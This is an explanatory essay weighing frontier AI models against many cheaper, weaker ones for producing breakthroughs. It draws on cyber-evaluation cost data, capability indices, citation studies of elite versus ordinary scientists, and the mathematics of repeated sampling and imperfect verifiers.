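# Do breakthroughs need frontier AI or many moderately capable systems?

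## What is being asked, and how is AI capability distributed today?

AI forecasters have not settled whether scientific and technical breakthroughs depend on the strongest available AI or can come from large numbers of cheaper, weaker systems. The answer affects which systems a research laboratory should buy and which a government should watch. AI models already search literature, write research code and propose proofs, and they vary enormously in ability and price. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date. Moderately capable systems are much more numerous and clearly weaker, but they can do ordinary professional tasks about as well as an average worker in the field.

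Most concretely, the question is whether a fixed budget is better spent running a few copies of the best model or very many copies of a weaker one.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published the cost of having a model attempt a long simulated cyberattack as an agent, acting over many steps with software tools. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write, and the unit of billing) cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and about $1.19 with V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. So $85 buys one attempt by the stronger model or about seventy-one by the weaker. On tasks that V4-Pro and the slightly older Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro is by far the better choice, at $0.28 per task against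 $12.50. In the long attack, though, V4-Pro got less far on average than either Claude model. Repeated attempts would probably still make V4-Pro the better buy if one in twenty succeeded, but they would add nothing if they all stalled at the same step.

Researchers measure the benefit of repeated attempts by coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. Coverage is of little use without a verifier, which is any way of deciding whether a result is correct, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a laboratory experiment or an expert's judgment. Checking an attack on a simulated network takes almost no effort, since the attacker either reaches the next machine or doesn't. Checking a new theory of ageing is slow and expensive, if it is possible at all.

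The budget here pays for inference compute, the computation used to run a model. The developer pays separately for training compute, the computation used to create the model, before anyone runs it.

### Geniuses, crowds and speed

The best-known picture of AI-driven discovery comes from *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei (2024), the chief executive of Anthropic. He argued that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years. He imagined millions of copies of one model, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, which he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains the phrase as machines with Nobel-level ability in many fields, including chemistry and engineering. Amodei used the image again in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and suggested that such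 systems might arrive within one to two years (Fortune, 2026).

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom thought the collective form was well suited to problems that split into parts that different workers can pursue at the same time and check separately. He doubted that quantity could always replace quality, and asked whether a building full of hack writers could produce a masterpiece like the one Proust wrote alone.

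Amodei's country of geniuses combines all of Bostrom's ingredients, since its members are brilliant, numerous and fast. The example therefore doesn't show which ingredient would produce the century of progress. To find out, one would keep the numbers and the speed, lower the quality to that of a competent professional, and see how much of that progress remains.

### What counts as a breakthrough

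The word "breakthrough" covers several sorts of event, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

A breakthrough can mean solving a long-standing problem. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in 1995, settled a claim more than 350 years old. Mathematicians knew what a proof had to show, and experts could check the argument line by line. They found a gap in the first version, which Wiles repaired with Richard Taylor.

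A breakthrough can mean a new concept that changes which problems people pose. In 1948, Claude Shannon defined information as a measurable quantity. This made it possible to ask how much data a noisy channel can carry, and the field of information theory grew from that question.

A breakthrough can also be a large advance that adds up through many small steps. In the 1960s, roughly one in ten children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia survived for five years, compared with about nine in ten now. Much of that gain came gradually, through many trials of new doses and combinations of drugs.

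Many cheap attempts look most promising where a verifier already exists, as it does for many mathematical problems, and in slow cumulative work like the leukaemia trials. Much of that cumulative work consists of coding, running experiments, searching the literature and checking results by known methods. New concepts seem to depend more on research taste, the skill of choosing problems and experiments and drawing the right lesson from the results. This is a starting assumption, and the history of science may not support it.

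In his newsletter Experimental History, the psychologist Adam Mastroianni sorts problems another way. In a weak-link problem, the outcome depends on the worst part. Food safety is one, because excellent food can't make up for the harm done by a single poisonous product. A car engine is another, because superb spark plugs don't help if the transmission is broken. In a strong-link problem, the outcome depends on the best result. Listeners play the music they like most and ignore the rest, and a venture capital fund can still do well after losing money on most of its start-ups if one of them becomes enormous. One field can contain both kinds of problem. In medicine, an average doctor is good enough for a routine procedure, but a patient with a terminal disease needs an exceptional one.

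Mastroianni calls science a strong-link problem. He argues that bad work hardly matters in the long run, because theories like phlogiston and geocentrism fell out of use while better ones stayed. He grants that bad ideas use up resources in the meantime, and that sorting the good from the bad can take longer than a lifetime.

On the strong-link view, only the best result counts. A funder can improve that result by backing better researchers or by backing more attempts, and venture capital relies heavily on the number of attempts. The view is therefore not quite a case for frontier models. It does justify disregarding the average quality of the output, provided somebody can find the good result.

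Even that goes too far for some of science. A reader of Mastroianni's essay objected that much research is an "average-level problem" because practitioners rely on many ordinary findings, such as the effects of common drugs, and benefit when the average study becomes more reliable. The objection seems right for advances that accumulate, where many mediocre studies would do real damage. Weak links also occur within individual projects. One false lemma invalidates a proof, however good the rest is, and a system that makes a small error at every tenth step will struggle with a long argument even if its best ideas are excellent.

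### Why "human-average" fits AI badly

Current AI models don't fit on the scale from human-average to genius that popular versions of the question use. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the best models outperformed PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions and on troubleshooting laboratory work. It also reported a success rate of just over 40% for these models on software tasks that take a person an hour. Such a model would outscore an average chemist on a written exam but might well do worse than an average programmer on an afternoon's work.

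The profile also changes quickly. In July 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, described a test in which models code alone for weeks at a time to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56%. Such a test would have been of little use for models that failed most hour-long tasks.

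"Moderately capable" is therefore a rough label for systems with uneven abilities. Such a system may know far more chemistry than the worker it resembles and still lose track of a project that the worker would finish. The label also goes out of date, because it depends on how capable frontier systems are at the time.

### The distribution in 2026

Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI calculates that the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. The table shows a selection from the same data. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of open-weight models, while developers of closed models keep the parameters private and sell access.

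| Model | Released | Access | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | closed | 162.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July 2026 | closed | 161.1 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | open-weight | 157.3 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 2026 | open-weight | 152.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | July 2026 | closed | 145.2 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | closed | 150.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | closed | 144.6 |
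| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | closed | 126.2 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lightest models, scores about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the index in spring 2025. Much of the argument about frontier models is therefore about timing. If a discovery needs a model that scores 162 today, a weaker class of model will probably reach that score within a year or two, so the advantage of frontier models is that they reach it first.

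The wait is easiest to measure for open-weight models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score. The average gap in score was 8 points, which the frontier would take about seven months to cover at 14 points a year, so the six-month figure is perhaps the better guide. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

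Kimi K3 has since narrowed the gap. When it was released in July, it scored about 5 points below the leader but above every model released before March 2026, so the lag was a little over four months even on the stricter test. This lag was measured on release day, when it is shortest.

All these figures may overstate how well open-weight models compare with closed ones. Edwards and Emberson note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones. Closed laboratories also do not always release their strongest models, and they restrict access to the strongest cyber abilities in particular.

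The lag also depends on the kind of task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. In cybersecurity, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The four-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks that each test a specific skill, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says it can't tell whether models stall because a particular step is too hard or because they fail to sustain a long plan.

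A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart points the same way. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, and failed at the hardest levels. A model can be 5 points behind on a broad index and much further behind on the hardest problems. Those problems matter most to anyone hoping for a breakthrough, so the average gap probably understates the value of frontier models to them.

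Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. It also reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier in 2025.

The top-ranked model changes often. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 later leaders up to June 2026. They held the top spot for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest-lasting of them, OpenAI's o1, held it for 98 days. Some of these changes reflect differences smaller than the margin of error, so the true turnover is somewhat slower. Still, a laboratory that insists on using the single best model would have to switch several times a year.

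Prices vary far more than scores. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) lists input prices from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens, a ratio of 15,000 to one. Few people would do research with the cheapest models, and among models that could plausibly compete for that work, the ratio is closer to the 71 to one in the AISI example.

The price of a fixed level of performance is falling fast, though estimates of the speed vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running each model on a benchmark from the number of tokens it used and their price at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, among models that offered the best score for the money, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. On graduate-level science questions, it fell about 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold in the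 lowest. The cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of three to eighteen a year, because frontier models became larger and reasoned for longer. Open-weight models filled most of the cheap and mid-range positions, while closed models had the lowest error rates.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a slower decline by comparing posted prices across the whole market while holding measured capability constant. Prices per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%), but did not fall in the last six months. Zhu's data do not establish any decline in the price per completed task. The two studies need not conflict, since they cover different months and Gundlach and colleagues tracked only the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu included everything on sale. Anyone who expects weak attempts to become ten times cheaper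 every year is relying on the more favourable estimate, from Gundlach and colleagues.

### Four answers

Forecasters and researchers give four main answers to the question of what breakthroughs need. The first is the strongest reasoning available, because some problems can't be solved by any number of weaker attempts. The second is many attempts, because with a good verifier, enough attempts by weaker systems will eventually include a correct one. The third is a variety of agents that divide the work and correct one another. The fourth is something other than intelligence, because slow experiments or scarce data limit the speed of the whole process however fast the other parts become. Computer scientists describe the arithmetic of such bottlenecks with Amdahl's law.

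## How much of human discovery comes from the best researchers?

Human science is a natural test of the first two answers because brilliant and ordinary researchers have worked side by side in it for centuries. Since the 1970s, sociologists have debated how much each group contributes. The Ortega hypothesis holds that progress accumulates from many modest contributions, and that the famous discoveries rest on them. It is named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who credited much of experimental science to men "astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre". He would probably have rejected the hypothesis, since he thought that geniuses built the framework in which mediocre people could do useful work. The Newton hypothesis holds that a small elite produces most of the important work and builds mainly on earlier work by a similar elite. It is named after Isaac Newton because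 of his remark about standing on the shoulders of giants.

### How unequal output is

Both sides accept that researchers differ enormously in output. Under Lotka's law, which the statistician Alfred Lotka published in 1926, the number of authors with *n* papers is proportional to 1/*n*². For every 100 authors who write one paper, about 25 write two, 11 write three and one writes ten. Under Price's law, which the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed in 1963, the square root of the number of authors in a field write half of its papers, so 100 people would write half the papers in a field of 10,000. If that field quadrupled in size, the group writing half its papers would only double. Later data fit Lotka's law better than Price's.

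The research blog Nintil reports that only 1% of the 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011 did so every year, but that 1% accounted for 40% of all papers and 87% of the papers with more than 1,000 citations. Seniority explains some of this, since the head of a laboratory is often listed as an author on everything the laboratory publishes.

The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that researchers' output at two leading American laboratories followed a log-normal distribution, the pattern that appears when many factors multiply together. If a good paper requires eight separate abilities, someone who is 50% better at each will produce about 26 times as much (1.5 to the eighth power). Small advantages could therefore produce very large differences in output, but this doesn't establish whether the most productive researchers depend on the work of others.

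### Do great papers rest on ordinary ones?

If major discoveries depend on modest work, important papers should cite plenty of obscure ones. Cole and Cole (1972) tested this in *The Ortega Hypothesis*. They took the most cited paper by each of 84 university physicists and looked up who wrote the works it cited. According to Nintil, researchers at nine leading departments made up 21% of physicists and received 60% of the citations. Holders of at least one award made up 26% and received 70%. Minor papers also cited eminent scientists disproportionately. Of the articles that *Physical Review* published in 1963, 80% received four citations or fewer in the 1966 index, and 47% received one or none.

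The Coles tentatively suggested that physics could train far fewer people without slowing down. They considered the objection that important papers might have needed the 15% to 20% of their cited work that came from outside the elite. They replied that the people who did this work had many "functional equivalents". It would be hard to replace Murray Gell-Mann, who proposed the quark, but much easier to replace someone he cited once. They said the same of technicians, whose tasks were vital but could be done by many people. Dixon (1972), in *Shoddy research*, a column for *The Spectator*, went further than citation counts can support, declaring that many of the papers from outside the elite were read by nobody except their authors.

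Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) repeated the test on a far larger scale in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*. They took every article and conference paper published in 2003 in 6,578 journals, along with the papers from 1996 onwards that these cited, and sorted both groups into classes by how often each paper was cited. In all four broad fields studied, top papers cited the top 1% of earlier work more than other papers did, whereas the Ortega hypothesis predicts that top and middling papers cite middling work equally often. In the life sciences, on Nintil's reading of their graph, more than half of the references in top papers went to the top 1%.

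The differences were much smaller in the physical sciences, a group that included mathematics and computer science, and smaller still in the social sciences. The social science result deserves little weight because the database covered only 3% of the references in those fields.

Fame could produce the same pattern if authors cite what everyone else cites. Bornmann and colleagues reran the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too new to have a citation record, and got nearly the same result. But authors writing in 2003 still knew who had written those papers, and *Science of science* (Fortunato, Bergstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports that an author's reputation markedly increases a paper's citations in its first years. This effect may be too small to explain the whole pattern. Nintil describes a study of scientists who won a prestigious Howard Hughes Medical Institute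 appointment. Their papers from the year before the appointment gained about three citations each on average, and their older papers gained none.

MacRoberts and MacRoberts (1987), in *Testing the Ortega hypothesis*, objected to the whole method. They called the results artefacts of faulty data and recommended suspending any policy based on them. Citations give incomplete credit. If a paper builds on ten earlier ones, later authors may cite only that paper, even though they still rely on the other ten. Technicians and instrument makers often get no citations, although the experimental science Ortega was writing about depends heavily on both. Authors also copy references from one another. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, traced persistent errors through the literature on the Ortega hypothesis and concluded that some authors had cited works without examining them.

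Nintil suggests that complete records would probably look even more unequal, because many papers use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), the standard method of copying DNA, without citing its inventors. PCR also supports the view that discovery depends on many other researchers, since it became practical thanks to an enzyme from a hot-spring bacterium that microbiologists had described in the 1960s without this use in mind.

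The citation tests show that top researchers draw mostly on other top researchers. But nobody has observed science without the rest, so the tests can't show that they are dispensable. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that a notable share of the references in the top papers they studied went to middling work, and that those top papers might have been impossible without it.

### What ability predicts

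Citation counts mix ability with luck, reputation and funding. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) uses a measure of ability from before careers began: scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. It follows the 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000. Their average score was 16 out of 42. Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematical publications and 4.3% more citations later in life, and points on the hardest problems were more predictive than points on the easy ones.

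The gap was widest for exceptional achievements. Gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the top ten programmes. That multiple is based on very few people, since only about 0.2% of the contestants, or roughly nine, ever won the medal. Still, the pattern suggests that ability matters more for solving long-standing problems than for routine output.

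Olympiad problems have known solutions, though, and contestants have only hours to find them, so scores provide little direct evidence of research taste. Circumstances mattered too. Contestants from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer publications and receive 56% fewer citations than equally high-scoring contestants from rich countries.

Another way to estimate what a top researcher contributes is to measure how collaborators' output changes when one dies. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active, and followed 5,267 pairs of star and collaborator. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% compared with that of similar researchers whose star co-authors had not died, and it did not recover. The fall was steeper for people who worked on topics close to the star's,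 but no steeper when the star had good connections at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Azoulay and his colleagues inferred that losing a source of ideas hurt the collaborators much more than losing a patron.

Each star had about 47 collaborators in the data. If they were equally productive, a 5% to 8% loss for each would add up to the whole output of two to four collaborators, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

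Stars may also hold a field back. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that outsiders published more in a field after its star died. An earlier version put the average increase at 8% (quoted in *Azoulay on Star Scientists*, Organizations and Markets, 2015). The newcomers drew on different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star. The collaborators' loss is therefore good evidence that top researchers supply ideas, but it overstates the loss to the field.

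### Quality multiplied by luck

Roberta Sinatra, Dashun Wang and colleagues published a model in 2016 that combines ability with the number of attempts. They based it on a study of more than 10,000 scientists with careers of at least 20 years, described in Kellogg Insight's *Why a Scientist’s Big Break May Be Just Around the Corner* (2016). A scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. When the researchers shuffled the order of each scientist's papers at random, the simulated careers looked just like the real ones.

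This suggested a lottery in which every paper is a ticket and prolific authors win more often because they hold more tickets. But a lottery with the same odds for everyone didn't fit the data. Scientists with an especially big hit also did better than it predicted on their other papers. The fit became almost perfect when the researchers gave each scientist a personal constant, Q:

impact of a paper = Q × *p*

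Here *p* is luck, drawn separately for each paper from the same distribution for all scientists. Q stayed stable over a career and predicted major prizes, including the Nobel, better than any other factor. A scientist's best result is Q multiplied by their luckiest draw, so it depends on both Q and the number of papers they write.

A made-up example illustrates the trade-off. In it, luck follows a log-normal distribution with a median of 1, and about two-thirds of papers fall between 0.37 and 2.7. The table gives the median luck of the luckiest paper and that paper's impact for two scientists.

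| Papers written | Luck of the best paper | Best impact if Q = 10 | Best impact if Q = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 45 | 134 |
| 100 | 11.7 | 117 | 352 |
| 1,000 | 24.5 | 245 | 734 |

The stronger scientist with ten papers typically beats the weaker one with a hundred. The weaker scientist needs about 150 papers, fifteen times as many, to match the stronger one. If the stronger scientist's Q were 100 instead of 30, the weaker one would need about 9,600. Extra attempts are therefore a practical substitute only when the gap in quality is small.

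The result depends on how often extreme luck occurs. If the chance of luck greater than *x* were 1/*x*, extremely lucky papers would be much more common, and ten times as many papers would make up for a tenfold gap in Q.

Q measures success at attracting citations, and Wang says that a high score doesn't necessarily mean someone is a better researcher. It could partly reflect a good laboratory. However, Fortunato and colleagues report that scientists' citation impact doesn't systematically rise or fall when they move to a much higher- or lower-ranked institution. The model also gives everyone some chance of a great result, so it can't represent a problem that a person could never solve no matter how often they tried.

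### The case for numbers

Many discoveries had more than one discoverer. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Calculus needed analytic geometry, and once that existed, more than one mathematician could take the next step. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that such cases are the norm in science. He counted about thirty discoveries by the physicist Lord Kelvin that other people had also made. He thought of a genius as someone who does alone what would otherwise take many scientists.

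Multiple discovery is good evidence that science seldom depends on one particular person. It is weaker evidence for the Ortega hypothesis, because the other discoverer was often brilliant too, as Leibniz was in the case of calculus.

Stephen Cole, who co-wrote the 1972 study, later produced better evidence that the number of scientists matters. He and G. S. Meyer (1985, summarised by Nintil) studied the hiring of assistant professors of physics, which rose and then fell between 1963 and 1975. If the number of good physicists grows more slowly than the total, as Price assumed, a larger intake should have contained a smaller proportion of good physicists. But the proportion whose work attracted citations hardly changed. Cole and Meyer concluded that scientific advance depends on how many people enter science, and that their data did not support the 1972 suggestion of cutting that number.

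Many of the people hired had little visible effect. Of those who started between 1963 and 1965, 45% received no citations in eleven years. Universities apparently couldn't tell in advance which recruits would go uncited, so they had to hire many people to get the productive ones.

Advances that build up in steps also favour having many researchers. Nintil breaks the history of CRISPR, a method of editing genes, into four steps: biologists noticed odd repeated sequences in bacteria, worked out their purpose, turned them into a tool and then improved the tool. Together these steps transformed genetics, though none of them overturned the framework of biology. New concepts in the foundations of physics, by contrast, may depend on very few people. The physicist Lee Smolin thinks that perhaps two dozen visionary theorists are working in that field outside the mainstream.

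The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that steady progress has needed ever more researchers. In many growth models, as Agarwal and Gaule explain, long-run growth is the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and Bloom and colleagues found that productivity had fallen sharply across a range of industries. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping up that pace in the 2010s took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. (They measured researchers by dividing research spending by skilled wages, so the figure partly reflects equipment.)

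Supporters of either hypothesis can use this result, because adding researchers kept chips improving for decades, but each additional researcher contributed less. Fortunato and colleagues describe something similar across science, where the number of publications doubles about every 15 years while the number of distinct concepts in titles and abstracts grows only linearly. Falling productivity could mean that the newcomers are less able or that the remaining problems are harder. The physics hiring data suggest that the problems are harder, at least for the 1960s and 1970s. In that case, better researchers would help, but they too would face diminishing returns.

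### What carries over to AI

The human record probably overstates what ability achieves by itself, because success also depends on resources. The stars in Azoulay and colleagues' study of sudden deaths had received an average of $11 million each in NIH grants. Family income matters even earlier. A study that Agarwal and Gaule cite found that American children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-median incomes. A laboratory can give a weaker AI model the same data, tools and experiments as a stronger one. The gap between their results would then be a much better measure of the difference in ability than the gap between elite and ordinary scientists is.

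The Coles' idea of functional equivalents applies more directly to AI. They thought that much of the necessary work in physics was work that many people could do. Moderately capable systems are best suited to that kind of work, which can be essential to a discovery without requiring a frontier model.

The argument from hiring applies less well to AI. Universities hired many physicists partly because they couldn't identify the good ones beforehand, whereas a developer can test one model and then run as many copies as it can afford. But the test has to measure research ability. Olympiad scores predicted human careers because people who solve hard contest problems tend to have other abilities that research requires. AI models' abilities are much more uneven, so a high score on a mathematics contest is weaker evidence that a model can do research.

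Copying also removes the scarcity that makes elite scientists so valuable. No university could hire a second Gell-Mann, and companies compete fiercely for AI researchers because so few are at the top, but anyone with access to a frontier model can pay for the computation to run another copy. Those copies would share the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so they might not bring the unfamiliar ideas that outsiders brought to a field after its leading scientist died.

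Without scarcity, the choice between quality and numbers depends largely on price. In the AISI example, $85 bought one attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 or about 71 by DeepSeek V4-Pro. If luck worked as it does in the table and somebody could pick out the best result, the 71 weaker attempts would beat the one stronger attempt unless the stronger model's Q were more than about ten times as high. Ten times the budget would buy ten attempts or 710, and the stronger model would then need only about five times the Q, because the luck of the best attempt grows more slowly as attempts accumulate. The case for the frontier model is therefore stronger when the budget is larger, even at the same prices.

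## When can many weaker attempts replace one stronger attempt?

Citations come in degrees, so the weaker scientist in the earlier example could always hope for a lucky paper. Many research problems are stricter: a proof works or it fails, and a program passes its tests or it doesn't. Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a particular problem on each attempt, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

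coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Averaging this over a set of problems gives the share that the model solves at least once. The table compares a weaker model with a frontier model that solves a problem 20% of the time.

| Weaker model's chance per attempt | Attempts needed to match one frontier attempt |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 2 |
| 1% | about 22 |
| 0.1% | about 223 |
| 0.01% | about 2,230 |
| 0 | no number is enough |

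At the 71-to-one price ratio in the AISI example, the weaker model would be the better buy if it succeeded more than about once in 320 attempts. The size of the budget doesn't change this threshold. Ten strong attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success, and so would 710 weak attempts for the same price, at a success rate of one in 320. In the citation example, by contrast, a larger budget favoured the stronger scientist.

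### What repeated sampling achieved

In *Large Language Monkeys*, the paper that made this strategy popular, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem in five sets, which covered school and competition mathematics, formal proofs, competitive programming and real software bugs. An open-weight DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% within 250 attempts, while the best system of the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Google's tiny Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% within 10,000.

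Gemma-2B's 300-fold gain is far smaller than the formula would predict. If the model had a 0.02% chance of solving each problem, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86% of them. The gain was smaller because the model's chance of success varies widely between problems. Suppose a model has an average success rate of 1% across 100 problems. If it has a 1% chance on each problem, 22 attempts at each will solve about 20 of them. If it always solves one and never solves the other 99, 22 attempts at each will still solve only one.

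*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows more generally that coverage stays below what the formula predicts from the average success rate. As the number of samples grows, coverage levels off at 1 − π₀, where π₀ is the share of problems that the model never solves.

Brown and colleagues may have hit such a ceiling with Pythia, a family of eight older models. None solved any competitive programming problem in 10,000 attempts on each, perhaps because their training included too little code. That many failures on a problem make a success rate above about 0.03% very unlikely, but they don't rule out a rate of one in a million.

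Repeated attempts with a weaker model often solved more problems than a stronger model did, for the same computation or less money. With the same amount of computation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 solved more mathematics problems and completed more formal proofs than the 70-billion-parameter version, though the larger version almost always did better on competitive programming. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. Five attempts were enough because the DeepSeek model had a fair chance of success on each one.

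Brown and colleagues also found that models from the same family had coverage curves of about the same shape, shifted sideways when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Within a family, a weaker model therefore needs a roughly constant multiple of the stronger model's attempts to reach the same coverage. That multiple can be used to estimate how many weaker attempts replace one stronger attempt, at least for problems that both models can solve.

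### Why the gains slow down

As the number of attempts, k, increased in these experiments, the negative logarithm of coverage fell as a power law, in proportion to k^(−b), where b depends on the model and the problems. Once coverage is high, the share of unsolved problems falls in almost the same way. If b is 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many attempts, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

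This puzzled Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, because the formula for a single problem predicts much faster progress. Each extra attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by 1 − p, so that chance should shrink exponentially. They checked the data problem by problem and found that it did shrink exponentially.

The slower curve comes from mixing problems of different difficulty. The model solves the easy ones early, which leaves those it has little chance of solving on any one attempt. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent b appears if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. In the simplest case, success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the share left unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is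 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99.

A laboratory could use this to estimate the value of more attempts before paying for them. In simulations, fitting the distribution of single-attempt success rates predicted the exponent as well as the usual method while using 100 to 10,000 times less computation. The forecast still depends on assumptions about problems the model has rarely or never solved, which are the problems that matter for a breakthrough.

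### Tests with newer models

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, repeated the comparison on command-line tasks, such as repairing code and configuring servers. They gave 32 attempts per task to GLM-5.2 and to two models with 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a consumer device. On 100 easier tasks, the small Tmax-9B solved 55.1% with one attempt and 84.0% within 32, while GLM-5.2 solved 72.8% with one. On 89 harder tasks, Tmax-9B rose from 31.5% to 61.8%, about level with GLM-5.2's single-attempt 62.3%. The other small model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved only 56.2% of the harder tasks within 32 attempts.

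On the harder tasks, the small models needed dozens of attempts to do almost as well as a model below the frontier did in one. The best systems on the public leaderboard for those tasks solve 87.4%.

*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compiled the results of 66 models on 1,055 competitive programming problems and found less benefit from repetition on hard ones. On these, older models succeeded on 3.8% of attempts and solved 7.0% of the problems within ten attempts. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 3.8% chance of success, ten attempts would have solved 32%. The older models mostly failed on the same problems repeatedly, so bad luck wasn't the main reason for their failures. Newer models solved 27.6% of the hard problems with one attempt.

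Meng and colleagues also tested whether progress has favoured hard problems. Most of the apparent shift was a general rise in ability. But models released since the arrival of reasoning models did somewhat better on the hardest problems than their results on easier ones predicted. The extra gain was enough to raise a success rate from about 18% to 25%. Average scores therefore slightly understate the newer models' gains on hard problems, though the evidence comes only from competitive programming.

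### When the verifier makes mistakes

Coverage counts a problem as solved even if nobody can tell which attempt solved it. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer but also wrongly accepts a share f of the failures. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

The table shows this chance for a verifier that wrongly accepts 1% of failures.

| Model's chance per attempt | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
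|---|---|
| 20% | 96% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

Making more attempts doesn't improve these odds. It only makes it more likely that the verifier will accept something.

Whether 50% is good enough depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A model that has a 1% chance of being right on each attempt, and keeps trying until the verifier accepts, will end up with a right answer half the time and a wrong answer half the time. The frontier model's single attempt produces a right answer 20% of the time and an accepted wrong answer only 0.8% of the time. If a wrong answer does more than about 60% as much harm as a right one does good, the single strong attempt is better.

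Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) drew a general limit from this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. If a strong model's single attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted answers are, the weak model can't catch up, however many attempts it makes.

They tested the limit on two sets of simple programming tasks. The original tests for each task served as the verifier, and a much more thorough set of tests showed which of the accepted programs worked. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the thorough ones. One program, which was supposed to pick the positive numbers out of a list, also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers. Some of the weaker models couldn't have matched one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

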